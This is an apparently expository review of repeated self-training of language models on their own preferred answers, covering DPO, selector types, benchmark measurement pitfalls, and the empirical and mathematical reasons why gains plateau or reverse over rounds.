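# Diminishing and Non-Monotonic Returns from Repeated Self-Training on a Language Model's Own Preferred Outputs

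## How a model is trained in rounds on its own preferred answers

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and, by multiplying those probabilities, to every possible answer to a prompt. It writes an answer by sampling words at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers first train the model to predict text from a large corpus, then adjust it with smaller sets of examples that show or rank good answers. At first people supplied most of these examples, which was expensive, and since 2022 several research groups have tried using the model to generate them instead.

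One family of methods trains a model in rounds on its own preferred answers. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, some procedure picks the better ones, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. The first rounds usually help. Later rounds often help less, and sometimes they improve one measure while worsening another, or undo earlier gains. The outcome depends a good deal on how the rounds are set up.

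### One round on one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the model writes four answers. A selector, meaning whatever decides which answers are preferred, scores them 4.5, 4, 3 and 1.5 out of 5. The top answer is labelled "chosen" and the bottom one "rejected", and together they form a preference pair. The middle two are not used. If all four answers tie, the prompt yields no pair. The method of pairing the best of four answers with the worst comes from *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023).

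The same thing happens on thousands of other prompts. Training on all the pairs then produces a new model, which ends the round (also called an iteration or cycle). In the next round, the new model generates the answers, and the selector scores those answers.

This resampling distinguishes the loop from training longer on one batch. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, compared the two on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, selecting answers by checking them against known solutions. Two ordinary rounds reached 78.0 percent accuracy, compared with 74.8 percent for one round with twice as many pairs. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, also checked answers against known solutions and found a smaller gap on the harder MATH problems, where three rounds reached 41.9 percent and one round with three times the answers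 reached 40.3. Full reinforcement learning draws new answers continually as the model changes, which takes more computation. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, credit fresh sampling with gains late in training, once the model has moved far from its starting point.

### The training step

Many of these loops train with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. For one preference pair, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

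$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the chosen ("winning") answer and *y_l* the rejected ("losing") one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model, a fixed copy from which DPO measures how far training has moved, gives to the same answer. Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less likely an answer has become, and its logarithm is zero if nothing has changed. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) equal to one half. A higher value of the positive number β keeps the new model closer to the reference model.

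At the start of training, the model and the reference are usually identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is –log ½, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2, about 1.39. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls only to 0.63, so pushing the two answers further apart can still reduce it a lot. With β at 0.5, the same change lowers the loss to 0.41.

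The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that one item beats another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed that β times the log-ratio can replace the reward, so a developer can train on pairs directly, without first fitting a reward model and running reinforcement learning against it.

The loss has the largest gradient on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order, and almost none on pairs that it already separates widely. It depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Pang and colleagues saw this on GSM8K and added a second term to the loss that directly raises the chosen answer's probability. After one round, their version scored 73.1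 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for plain DPO on the same pairs.

### Where the loop came from

The earliest of these loops did not train on rejected answers. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, trained it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. The model could not learn this way from questions it never solved, so for those the team put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. Singh and colleagues later dropped the hints because, in their early trials, the hints led to many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

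Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied the idea to translation, where no single answer is correct. A separate model trained on human ratings scored the translations. After sampling each batch, they trained the translation model several times, each time on a smaller, higher-scoring subset. On one German–English dataset, a second batch of sampling raised the average score from 77.8 to 83.1. The scoring model had also selected the training data, so the higher score alone does not show that the translations improved. Human raters did, however, prefer ReST's translations to those of an ordinary supervised model.

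Xu and colleagues then added preference pairs and DPO, kept a fixed reward model to select answers, and called the method iterative DPO. Its second round raised the win rate against a fixed opponent from 50.2 to 53.6 percent. A month later, in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with the model being trained, arguing that a fixed reward model limits how much the loop can improve the model.

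### Four kinds of selector

In self-judging, the model that wrote the answers also scores or compares them, following a prompt. Yuan and colleagues asked the model for a score from 0 to 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

A model's own confidence can also be used to select answers, without such a prompt. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled eight solutions to each mathematics problem and counted the final answers. If enough of the eight agreed, a solution with the most common answer became the chosen one and a solution with the least common answer became the rejected one. The method assumes that correct solutions reach the same answer while mistaken ones reach different answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) instead uses an answer's log-probability under the current model as the reward. Selection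 by log-probability and selection by written judgment are both called "self-rewarding", but they can favour different answers.

A separate reward model is a network that scores answers and usually stays fixed over all rounds. It adds outside information, generally from human ratings, along with any errors of its own.

The strictest way to select outputs is to check them against known answers. A program compares the final result with a stored solution, or runs generated code against tests. This method works only for tasks where such a check exists, and it does not examine the reasoning behind the result.

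Findings under one selector may not hold under another. Prasad and colleagues tested three selectors, each for two rounds, on Llama-3 8B, which initially solved 41.2 percent of GSM8K. Training on answers chosen by a separate reward model raised accuracy to 50.1 percent, compared with 63.9 percent for majority vote and 64.3 percent for known answers. The reward model produced the smallest gain even though it had been trained on data that included GSM8K's training problems. When eight sampled answers were put to a vote at test time, accuracy in the reward-model run fell from 70.0 to 61.3 percent in the second round, while the other two runs lost less than half a point. The selector was not the only difference between the runs, since the majority-vote run also added model-written problems in round two and gave more weight to pairs with a clear margin. Even so, the gap is large enough to justify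 naming the selector for every experiment that follows.

Selection also separates these loops from the ones behind "model collapse", a term that became widely known through a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. In those loops, each generation of a model trains on text from the generation before, and nothing picks out the better text. A rare phrase missing from one sample has little chance of appearing in the next, so common patterns spread and unusual ones vanish. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call collapse inevitable for a language model that sees no fresh human text, with all probability eventually gathering on a single outcome. That conclusion does not apply to a loop whose selector checks answers against facts outside the model, because such a selector adds information in every round. The contrast is less clear when the selector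 is the model's own confidence.

### What passes from one round to the next

When a round ends, the developer can continue training the latest model or return to the original model and train it on the latest data. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) call these options accumulating and resetting in *AdaSTaR*. Resetting keeps only the data, so it discards any damage to the model's weights from earlier rounds. Singh and colleagues reset the model every round, and their later rounds still improved on MATH, so better data account for at least part of the gain from repetition.

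The usual reason for restarting is to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training problems so closely that it does worse on others. Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the last model on programming problems, using known answers to select outputs. The two methods did about equally well on the kind of problem used in training, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming test not used in training. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeated DPO could strengthen a personality trait planted in a small model when each round continued from the last model, but did not when each round restarted.

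Continuing also requires choosing a reference model for DPO. Pang and colleagues, Prasad and colleagues, and *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) all used the previous round's model. Because that reference changes every round, it limits how far the model can move in one round but not how far it can end up from the original after four or five. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which selects answers with a separate reward model, instead uses a blend of the current and earlier models as its reference.

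Each round can use new prompts or repeat the same ones. Repeating them takes less work but tends to use up the useful pairs. As a model improves, more of its answers to a familiar problem agree, and it becomes hard to find one to reject. Pang and colleagues made their sampling more random in rounds three and four for this reason. In the majority-vote run of Prasad and colleagues, the original problems supplied about 5,300 training examples in round one and only 1,400 in round two, partly because the researchers had raised the required level of agreement. Newly written problems made up the difference.

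Reuse also skews how often a model trains on each question. Koh and colleagues selected outputs by checking them against known answers, and counted how often each science question entered training over ten rounds. Easy questions came up 10 to 13 times and hard ones once or twice. Across six datasets, 72 percent of the questions in the least-used quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

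| Work | Selector | Each round starts from | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | Known answers | Original model | Same set |
| Gulcehre and colleagues | Separate reward model | Last model | Same set |
| Singh and colleagues | Known answers | Original model | Same set |
| Xu and colleagues | Separate reward model | Original model, in runs with the paper's own loss | New in round two, plus the first round's data |
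| Yuan and colleagues | Self-judging | Last model | New each round |
| Pang and colleagues | Known answers | Last model | Same set |
| Prasad and colleagues | Majority vote | Last model | Original set plus new ones |

### How researchers measure progress

The usual measure for open-ended requests is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, normally another language model, prefers the model's answer to a fixed opponent's. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. AlpacaFarm, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues used, compares answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2.0 also has 805 prompts but uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, so the same model will score far lower on it.

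Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, and answers can get longer over rounds of self-training. In Yuan and colleagues' self-judging run, the average length more than doubled over two rounds of DPO. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this bias. It is calculated by fitting a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one input, and then estimating how often the evaluated model would win if both answers were equally long. Any other bias in the judge, such as one towards bulleted lists or a confident tone, still affects the figure.

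When answers can be marked right or wrong, researchers report pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a problem is independently correct with probability *p*, pass@k for that problem is 1 – (1 – *p*)^k. A benchmark score is the average over its problems.

Pass@1 and pass@10 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two test problems on half its tries, so its pass@1 is 50 percent and its pass@10 is 99.9 percent. After a round of training, it solves the first problem every time but the second on only one try in ten. Its pass@1 rises to 55 percent, but its pass@10 falls to about 83 percent because all ten tries now fail on the second problem about a third of the time.

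## What has been measured from one round to the next

Researchers usually test the model after every round. If $s_0$ is the starting model's score and $s_t$ is the score after round *t*, the gain from round *t* is $s_t - s_{t-1}$. In a plateau, the gains shrink towards zero but the score does not fall. In a decline, the score peaks and then drops. Researchers who run more than one test may also find a divergence of measures, in which one score rises while another falls over the same rounds.

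A plateau is hard to tell from a decline in a short series of rounds, because every score has some error. If a model's true ability stays level over its last three rounds, each of them is equally likely to get the highest score, so two times out of three the series will seem to peak before the final round and then fall. A drop is good evidence of a decline only when it clearly exceeds the error in the scores.

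### A plateau with known answers

The clearest plateau comes from Pang and colleagues, who trained the chat version of Llama 2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. They tested it on GSM8K, on MATH, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
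| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |

On GSM8K, the gains in successive rounds were 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. Some shrinkage is unavoidable because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer left to correct, but the share of remaining mistakes that each round removed also fell, from 39 percent to 18, 14 and less than 3 percent. On MATH, the gains fell from 5.2 points to 0.9 while the model was still failing about four problems in five. Running out of mistakes to correct therefore cannot explain the plateau.

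A shortage of training pairs may explain some of the decline in gains. On ARC, the supply fell from about 20,000 pairs to 11,000 and then 5,000 as wrong answers became scarcer. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues kept the supply at 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round, but the gains still shrank. They suspect the fixed set of problems was the cause, though they did not repeat the rounds with new problems.

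The last gains are too small to distinguish from zero. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so the half-point gain in round three amounts to about six questions, and each score has a standard error of about one point. The runs ended after round three, so it is unknown whether another round would have kept scores level or lowered them.

### Divergence in the first self-judging run

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* is the best-known self-judging experiment. Yuan and colleagues first trained the pretrained version of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and on 1,630 worked examples of how to score an answer. The resulting model, M1, had not yet learned from its own preferred answers.

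M1 then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored every answer three times. The team averaged the scores and trained M1 with DPO on the 3,964 resulting preference pairs to produce M2. The team repeated these steps with M2, which yielded 6,942 pairs and M3. M1 is the first of the paper's three iterations, but there were only two rounds of self-training.

When the team left out the scoring examples, the model gave most answers a 4. Because of these ties, the first round produced only 541 usable pairs and the second only 429, and the resulting models performed far worse than M2 and M3.

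The table gives the main results. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Agreement with human rankings is the share of answer pairs that the model's scores ranked in the same order as people did. The next nine rows are ordinary tests with fixed answers, covering science, common sense, mathematics and factual knowledge.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
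| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| ARC-Easy (%) | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 84.99 | 84.27 | 83.29 |
| SIQA (%) | 53.02 | 51.23 | 49.28 |
| PIQA (%) | 82.92 | 81.94 | 80.79 |
| GSM8K (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
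| Natural Questions (%) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |
| MMLU (%) | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |
| OpenBookQA (%) | 57.60 | 57.60 | 58.40 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The first three measures rose in both rounds. Seven of the nine fixed-answer tests fell in both rounds, MMLU barely changed, and OpenBookQA rose slightly at the end. These declines occurred while the win rate was still climbing by about five points a round.

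Yuan and colleagues describe performance on the fixed-answer tests as roughly maintained. They note that the training prompts resembled Open Assistant conversations and had little to do with these tests, so some loss was to be expected. OpenAI had seen similar losses when it trained InstructGPT on human feedback and called them an "alignment tax". The team adds that several of the tests score a model by which option it assigns the highest probability, not by an answer it writes, and DPO did not train that ability.

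Whether "maintained" is fair depends on the starting point. Compared with the original pretrained Llama 2, M3 was slightly better on GSM8K (57.7 percent against 56.8) and much better on Natural Questions, but worse on ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy. That comparison combines the effects of the supervised training that produced M1 and the two rounds that followed. Only the comparison with M1 isolates the rounds, and it shows widespread losses. The point about option probabilities does not apply to GSM8K or Natural Questions, because both require the model to generate the answer.

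No single drop in score is conclusive. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a 2.6-point drop could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to lower scores on seven tests twice in a row. However, all the figures come from the same three models, and repeating the experiment might give different results.

M3 did worse than M1 on GSM8K, a mathematics test where a program checks the final number, but GPT-4's grades for mathematics on MT-Bench rose from 3.05 to 3.50. The two tests use different problems, and MT-Bench has only ten in mathematics, so the rise may be noise. GPT-4 may also have given credit for fuller explanations.

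Length complicates the win rate in the same way, because the AlpacaEval figures in the table are raw win rates, not corrected for the growth in answer length. In blind comparisons by human raters on 50 prompts, M3 had a larger advantage over a supervised baseline than M2 did. But the raters were the paper's own authors. People can also favour longer answers, so the experiment does not separate better answers from longer ones.

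The model's agreement with human rankings kept rising, but a stricter measure of its judging levelled off. Of the answers that M1 gave a perfect score, people had ranked 41.5 percent first. The figure was 44.3 percent for M2 and 43.2 percent for M3. People had written the answers in this test, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the model ranked its own.

### Four rounds with length under control

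*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a longer version of this experiment as a baseline for a new method. The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller and newer model, and drew 5,000 prompts from a pool of 20,000 in each round. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and scored each one eleven times. To keep answers from growing longer, the researchers changed how they formed pairs, choosing the shortest of the answers that scored close to the best and rejecting the longest of those that scored close to the worst. The average answer stayed at about 2,000 characters in all four rounds.

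A year later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of self-judging on Llama-3.1-8B in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, again as a baseline. They used a different set of prompts in each round and did not control length. Both teams measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult technical requests. The teams used different judge models, so the figures can be compared along a row but not between the two runs.

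| Run | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, baseline | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| | Arena-Hard | 24.2 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, baseline | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| | Arena-Hard | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 |

In the first run, the AlpacaEval gains grew from 1.5 points to 3.5 and then 4.5 before dropping to 0.6. This may be the start of a plateau, but the only evidence is one small gain. In the second run, the gain fell almost to zero in round three, which might also have been called a plateau if the run had stopped there, and then recovered to 2.4 points.

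Arena-Hard scores fell in the fourth round of both runs, by 0.9 points in the first run and 0.6 in the second. The 95 percent intervals extend about two points either side of the scores in the first run and more than one point in the second, so neither drop establishes a decline. The dip is somewhat more interesting because two teams saw it, but it would often appear even if performance had only plateaued.

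The length rule affected the fourth round's results more than the extra round of training did. After round three of the first run, the length-controlled win rate was 34.87 percent and the raw win rate was 34.59 percent. When the researchers repeated round four without the rule, the length-controlled rate fell to 34.68 percent and the raw rate rose to 36.11 percent. With a stronger version of the rule, the length-controlled rate rose to 35.83 percent and the raw rate fell to 31.95 percent. The same round can therefore look like a small gain or a clear loss, depending on the strength of the rule and which win rate is used.

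The paper's new method, which also trains the model to judge, reached 39.44 percent in round four, although by then its judge had drifted towards giving almost everything top scores.

The losses that were part of the divergence in the original experiment did not recur in the run by Wang and colleagues. The GSM8K score rose from 53.0 percent at the start to 53.2, 54.6, 54.9 and 55.0 percent over the four rounds. The ARC-Challenge score stayed between 53.8 and 54.1 percent in all four rounds, slightly above its starting level. The model solved 38 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval after the first round and 39 after each of the others.

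The difference has several possible explanations. Many of the prompts in the newer run came from UltraFeedback, a broader collection than Open Assistant, which fits the idea that irrelevant prompts caused the earlier losses. But the model was also much smaller, and its answers grew far less over the rounds, from 1,567 to 1,882 characters. No experiment has varied these factors separately. For now, the divergence that Yuan and colleagues measured is a real result from one run, but it can't be treated as a general property of self-judging.

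### Declines in the third round and later

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found much larger drops. They took two models that had already been through DPO, Zephyr-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B, and used the models' own probabilities to select answers. Their method, DICE, samples 16 answers to each prompt and gives each a score:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\alpha|y|$$

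The first term is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, with the previous round's model as the reference. The second term subtracts a length penalty, where |*y*| is the number of characters. The researchers set α so that chosen and rejected answers had about the same average length. Without this penalty, the chosen answers in Zephyr's first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

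DICE also mixes some pairs from the original preference dataset into each round to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from that dataset. For comparison, the team trained the same two models by self-judging, using Yuan and colleagues' scoring prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Selector | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
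| Zephyr-7B | DICE | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
| Zephyr-7B | Self-judging | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | DICE | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | Self-judging | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |

With DICE, both models lost about seven points in round three and ended below their level after round one. With self-judging, the Llama model lost five points and ended below its starting score. These drops are several times the standard error, which is about 1.5 points because there are only 805 test prompts. The Zephyr model's decline with self-judging is small enough to be noise.

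Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause was reusing the same prompts in every round. The two four-round runs above used varied prompts and were still improving in round three, which supports this. But Pang and colleagues reused their problems for four rounds without any decline. Reusing prompts may do more harm when the selector can make mistakes, but no experiment has tested that directly.

The settings are another possible cause. The team used AlpacaEval 2.0 scores to choose β and the share of old pairs to mix in, then kept both fixed across rounds. Values that worked well early may have been wrong for round three. Choosing them on the same benchmark could also have inflated the early scores, although the preferred mixing shares did equally well on Arena-Hard.

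The training step itself may cause some of the decline. In a control run, Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr repeatedly on pairs from the original dataset, with no self-generated answers. Its win rate rose to 13.40 percent in the first round and fell to 4.96 percent in the second. The same training did not harm the Llama model. It is also unclear whether DICE's selector got worse over time. The selector agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8 percent of 500 answer pairs from the first round, but the team did not repeat the check for later rounds.

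Other researchers have seen declines in runs of similar or greater length. *TPMM-DPO* reports a decline in the third round with a separate reward model. *CREAM* (2024) extends self-judging on Llama-3 to a series of six models, M1 to M6, with M1 produced by supervised training. Performance began to degrade at M2 and later fell drastically. With a modified loss that relies less on preferences the model ranks inconsistently, results improved up to M4 and declined little afterwards. The average over five tests was 80.2 percent at M1 and 83.1 percent at M5.

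Training without rejected answers can also end in a decline. In another baseline, Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B score its own answers and then trained it only on the best ones. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 8.73 percent to 9.04 and then 9.58, but fell to 8.82 and then 6.63. Its Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores also ended below their starting levels. Yuan and colleagues had tried something similar with 11,254 answers that received perfect scores, and found no improvement.

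### Longer runs with known answers

Accuracy can also decline over repeated rounds when the training questions have known answers. *Better, Faster* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on medical exam questions. The main experiments run for three rounds, but in an extra five-round experiment, accuracy rose and then fell for both STaR and the method of Singh and colleagues, which train only on correct solutions. The paper's own method, which collects more of the difficult examples, kept improving, but by less each round. The researchers suggest that the older methods overfitted to easy questions.

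The most severe collapse occurred under reinforcement learning. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, used it to train Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on programming problems. A program ran each answer and gave a reward of one if it was correct and zero otherwise. In one long run, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 25 to 81 percent in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, even though the type of problem and the reward rule stayed the same.

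Lin then divided training into ten stages of 20 steps, each continuing from the last, and repeated this with several random seeds. The rise and fall appeared at both model sizes. After the ten stages, average pass@1 was 4.9 percent for the smaller model and 11.8 percent for the larger one. Stopping each stage soon after the expected peak and starting the next from the best checkpoint raised the larger model's final average to 22.2 percent.

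These results do not carry over directly to loops that use DPO, because Lin's basic runs used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that is easy to destabilise. GRPO, a newer algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, raised the larger model's final average to 20.7 percent without any special stopping rule. But even with an accurate selector, pass@1 fell by about 17 points from its peak to the end of a typical stage, much as it had under REINFORCE.

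### What short runs can miss

Lin's measurements show that a steep fall can begin and end inside a single round, so it matters when researchers test a model. Developers often avoid such a fall by saving several checkpoints and keeping the best. Yuan and colleagues saved one every 200 steps and had Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compare each with the one before. Pang and colleagues used 1,000 held-out problems to decide how long to train. This practice is sensible, but the published scores therefore come from a well-chosen checkpoint in each round. A loop that always trained for a fixed number of steps could perform worse.

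The choice of which rounds to publish has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues present two rounds in their main results and put the third, where the losses appear, in an appendix. In their comparison of five models, Wang and colleagues show only the best round for each method. *ImProver 2* (2026), which applies the method of Pang and colleagues to rewriting formal proofs, selects the best round separately for each goal. Performance peaked in round two on the measure of how much a proof depends on other results, and in round three on length and modularity, then levelled off or got worse.

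The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because most of the longer self-judging runs come from papers that propose an alternative and use plain self-judging as the baseline. The researchers had more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune the baseline. Chen and colleagues, for instance, gave their self-judging models no special training in how to score answers, although Yuan and colleagues had found such training important.

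Another weakness is that the preference-training papers above rarely repeat a training run. The intervals on Arena-Hard scores reflect the limited number of test prompts, not how much the scores would vary if the model were trained again. That variation can be large. When Lin combined GRPO with early stopping, two of three seeds beat GRPO alone and the other collapsed in the last stage. The average was 17.0 percent, with an interval from 0 to 28.1. DPO may well be steadier, but these papers include too few repeated runs to tell.

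Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently reran an existing method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. Their loop uses an outside model to rate the answers and adds a stronger model's answer to the candidates, so it is not purely self-training. Over three rounds, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 percent. But in the third round, results got worse against one opponent and better against another. The researchers conclude that a single run is not enough to tell saturation from noise.

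A model that beats its predecessor may not score higher against a different opponent, because preferences between answers need not form a consistent order. Model B may usually beat A, and C may usually beat B, while C does no better than A against a fourth model. The theory behind the method in Tsai and colleagues' study guarantees, under ideal conditions, that each new model will beat the previous one, but not that it will score higher against a fixed opponent. The head-to-head results in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where M3 won 47.7 percent of comparisons with M2 and lost 12.5 percent, should therefore be read alongside the AlpacaEval figures.

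Those figures depend on a language model as judge, and the correction for length removes only one of its weaknesses. Tsai and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who submitted a single response, designed to exploit the judge, for every AlpacaEval prompt and achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent. The self-training loops weren't designed to do this, but a loop that selects answers with one language model and tests them with another can reward flaws that neither model detects. Tests with known correct answers avoid that problem, though they cover only a narrow part of what people ask a model to do. Their scores can also hide other losses. Lin cites work by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which pass@1 rose over the rounds while the model's answers became less varied.

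## Why gains shrink even when selection is accurate

Pang and colleagues measured a plateau even though a program checked every final answer against a known solution, so mistakes by the selector can't be the whole reason that gains shrink. A simpler cause is that selection needs a mixture of better and worse answers, and every successful round leaves fewer of the worse ones.

### Repeated selection as one optimization

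Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the mathematics of this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which show a user four pictures for each request. The pictures users pick can end up in the training data of later models. The same mathematics describes a language model answering a single prompt.

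Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer *x* after *t* rounds. In the next round, the model writes *K* answers independently, and the selector picks one of them at random, with better answers more likely to win. If *r* is the reward, the chance of picking answer $x_k$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model extended from two items to *K*. Training then fits the next model to the winning answers. If the fit is perfect, the new probability of an answer is its old probability times a multiplier:

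$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+S}\right]$$

Here *S* is the sum of $e^r$ over the other *K* – 1 answers, and the expectation averages over everything those answers could be. The multiplier always stays below *K*, so with four candidates no answer can become more than four times as likely in one round. As *K* grows, the average of $e^r$ among the competitors settles at its expected value under the current model, and the formula becomes much simpler:

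$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer and only makes the probabilities add up to one. Apart from that shared factor, each round multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r(x)}$, so *t* rounds multiply it by $e^{t\,r(x)}$.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback leads to an expression of the same form. The objective is to maximize average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Setting β to 1/*t* gives exactly the result of *t* rounds of selection, so ten rounds are equivalent to a single optimization with β at 0.1. Adding rounds has the same effect as weakening the penalty for moving away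 from the starting model, and it supplies no new information about which answers are good.

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective, so an ideal DPO loop with a fixed reward behaves similarly. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, *t* rounds produce the same model as one round with β divided by *t*. If every round used the original model as its reference, an ideal second round would produce the same model as the first.

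### How much a round can gain

Ferbach and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the gain from each round, which they call Lemma 2.2:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward of any answer the starting model can give. The important term is the variance, which measures how much the answers differ in quality.

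The proof compares the candidates in pairs. If the selector picked at random without regard to reward, the expected value of $e^r$ would stay the same. With $u_i$ as shorthand for $e^{r(x_i)}$, favouring better answers raises it by

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i<j}(u_i-u_j)^2}{u_1+\dots+u_K}\right]$$

There are *K*(*K* – 1)/2 pairs, and the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. The denominator is at most *K* times $e^{r_*}$. Together, these give the lemma.

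Since the squares cannot be negative, the expected value of $e^r$ never falls. It also cannot rise above $e^{r_*}$, so the total gain is limited and the variance must shrink towards zero. The process stops only when every answer the model still gives has the same reward.

The process approaches the starting model restricted to its best answers. If one answer was three times as likely as another equally good answer at the start, it stays three times as likely. This result assumes that the starting model gives top-scoring answers with nonzero probability, since selection can only make answers the model can already produce more common.

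### A worked example

Suppose 28 percent of a model's answers to a prompt are good, with a reward of 2, and the rest are poor, with a reward of 0. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, each round with many candidates multiplies the odds of a good answer by about 7.39. Over three rounds, the odds rise from 0.39 to 2.87, 21.2 and 157. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with four candidates.

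| Round | Good answers, many candidates (%) | Gain (points) | Variance of $e^r$ | Good answers, four candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28.0 | – | 8.2 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 7.8 | 57.9 |
| 2 | 95.5 | 21.3 | 1.8 | 86.2 |
| 3 | 99.4 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 97.2 |

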